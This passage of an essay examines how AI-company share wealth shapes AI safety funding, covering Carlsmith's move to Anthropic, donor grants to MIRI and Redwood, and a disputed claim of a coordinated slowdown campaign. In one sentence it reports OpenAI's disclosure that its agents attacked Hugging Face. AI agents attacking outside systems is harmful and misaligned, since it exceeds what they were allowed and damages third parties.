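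He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought that in a wiser world nobody would allow any of them to try. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He also worried that the company was absorbing too much of the field's talent, and accepted that he was making this worse.

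Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely in his own name. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost value. One reader thought his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* made a complete case against taking the job and then announced that he was taking it. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the arguments different weights. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter wanted him to refuse shares because his independence might matter a lot one day. Someone replied that a warning might be more credible from a person who would lose money if it were heeded, but thought that having no such stake was better for convincing the public.

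A career move like this doesn't show that a funder has gone easy on a company. Carlsmith mainly did research, and his essay is harsher about Anthropic than many outsiders are. The more worrying case would be a grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years and is now deciding whether to fund its fiercest critic, because that hope could influence her decision without anyone telling her what to do.

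### Sincere warnings and dependent budgets

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to people who think AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or to get rules that shut out competitors. He points out that Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he quit.

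This convincingly answers the claim that the warnings are a sales trick, because Amodei can't have been promoting a company he founded eight years later. It also slightly eases the concern about funding, because it shows that the basic worry doesn't depend on Anthropic's money.

It doesn't answer Williams, who is complaining about what the movement will do. Two people can be equally and sincerely afraid of AI, yet one may want to ban superintelligence while the other wants to build it carefully. If donors with AI shares give the second person $20 million and the first $1 million, the second will hire more researchers, publish more papers and train more of the next generation. After ten years, careful building will look like the field's considered opinion, even if everyone involved was honest throughout.

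Alexander's independent evidence also has a funding link to Tallinn. The survey's lead author, Katja Grace, runs AI Impacts, which received money from Tallinn's grant programme in 2021. The respondents had no reason to please Tallinn, so the link hardly affects the result, but it shows how much of the field he has funded.

The best test is to look at which groups donors with AI wealth fund. In 2025, Tallinn's fund offered up to $1.6 million in matching money to MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. That counts against the claim that AI wealth can't pay for opposition. Redwood, whose research helps companies use models they can't fully trust, received more than twenty times as much from Coefficient Giving that year. Two grants from different donors don't establish a pattern, and Redwood may have had better uses for the money. Williams's charge would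 be much stronger or much weaker depending on whether a full list of grants showed the same disparity.

### Was there a coordinated campaign?

Wang (2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, claiming that effective altruists planned in advance to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown in AI. The article starts with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two congressmen introduced AI bills two days later. On 28 July, with help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, 1,300 employees of American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

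Wang's evidence consists mostly of shared employers, funders and donations:

- Both congressmen had Anthropic among their largest sources of campaign money. American companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, so this money must have come from Anthropic's employees or a political committee.
- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had been a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. He worked there from 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed.
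- Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave money to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic supports. He is also the researcher who told Fortune how many of his colleagues think Anthropic may get everyone killed.

Alexander's essay, which defends the warnings, describes a closer link. In 2017 Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, hired Hedley at OpenAI. Hedley, who later helped with the letter, proposed a coalition of AI companies that would avoid a dangerous race, so the idea behind the letter was nine years old.

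The evidence shows a network of people who know each other, share some funders and can organise a letter within a week. The letter's organisers openly named the two non-profits that helped them. But Wang gives no message, plan or instruction from before July, and he would need one to show premeditation. The same method could tie the Stanford Review to Peter Thiel, who co-founded the newspaper and invested early in DeepMind, but that wouldn't show why the newspaper published the article either.

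Wang and Williams cite many of the same ties, but one thinks those ties produced a campaign to slow AI down and the other thinks they prevent serious opposition. Both could be partly right if people in the network favour a moderate slowdown that Anthropic would accept. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The protesters outside its headquarters wanted much more than this.

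### What funders can do

Recusal works when one member of a panel has a conflict. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 rule could keep a recommender out of decisions about her own organisation. But the rule couldn't remove Tallinn's interest in Anthropic, because the fund spends his money. A donor in his position can give the final decision to people who own no AI shares, or sell his own.

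Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a non-profit, so they won't get richer if Anthropic does well. The non-profit will, and perhaps so will the groups it supports. Its name isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold any shares or whom it funds. Publishing both would take little effort. Dan Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares completely, which was a cleaner solution but left him no shares to give away.

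Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, and Carlsmith's essay is a good example. Disclosure helps grantees less, because they may know where their money comes from and still be unable to replace it.

The most popular remedy is to find other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and Moskovitz, roughly a fifth of its total. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says effective altruists learned from FTX's collapse not to rely too heavily on one funder. But ten donors who all work at Anthropic are little safer than one, because their wealth depends on the same share price. METR avoids this risk by refusing donations from AI companies' employees, but the amount it gives up will rise sharply once those employees can sell their shares.

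Funders who want independent critics could sell the shares as soon as the rules allow and pay several years of grants in advance. A group with three years' salaries in the bank can call for a ban on Anthropic's main project without putting next year's budget at risk.
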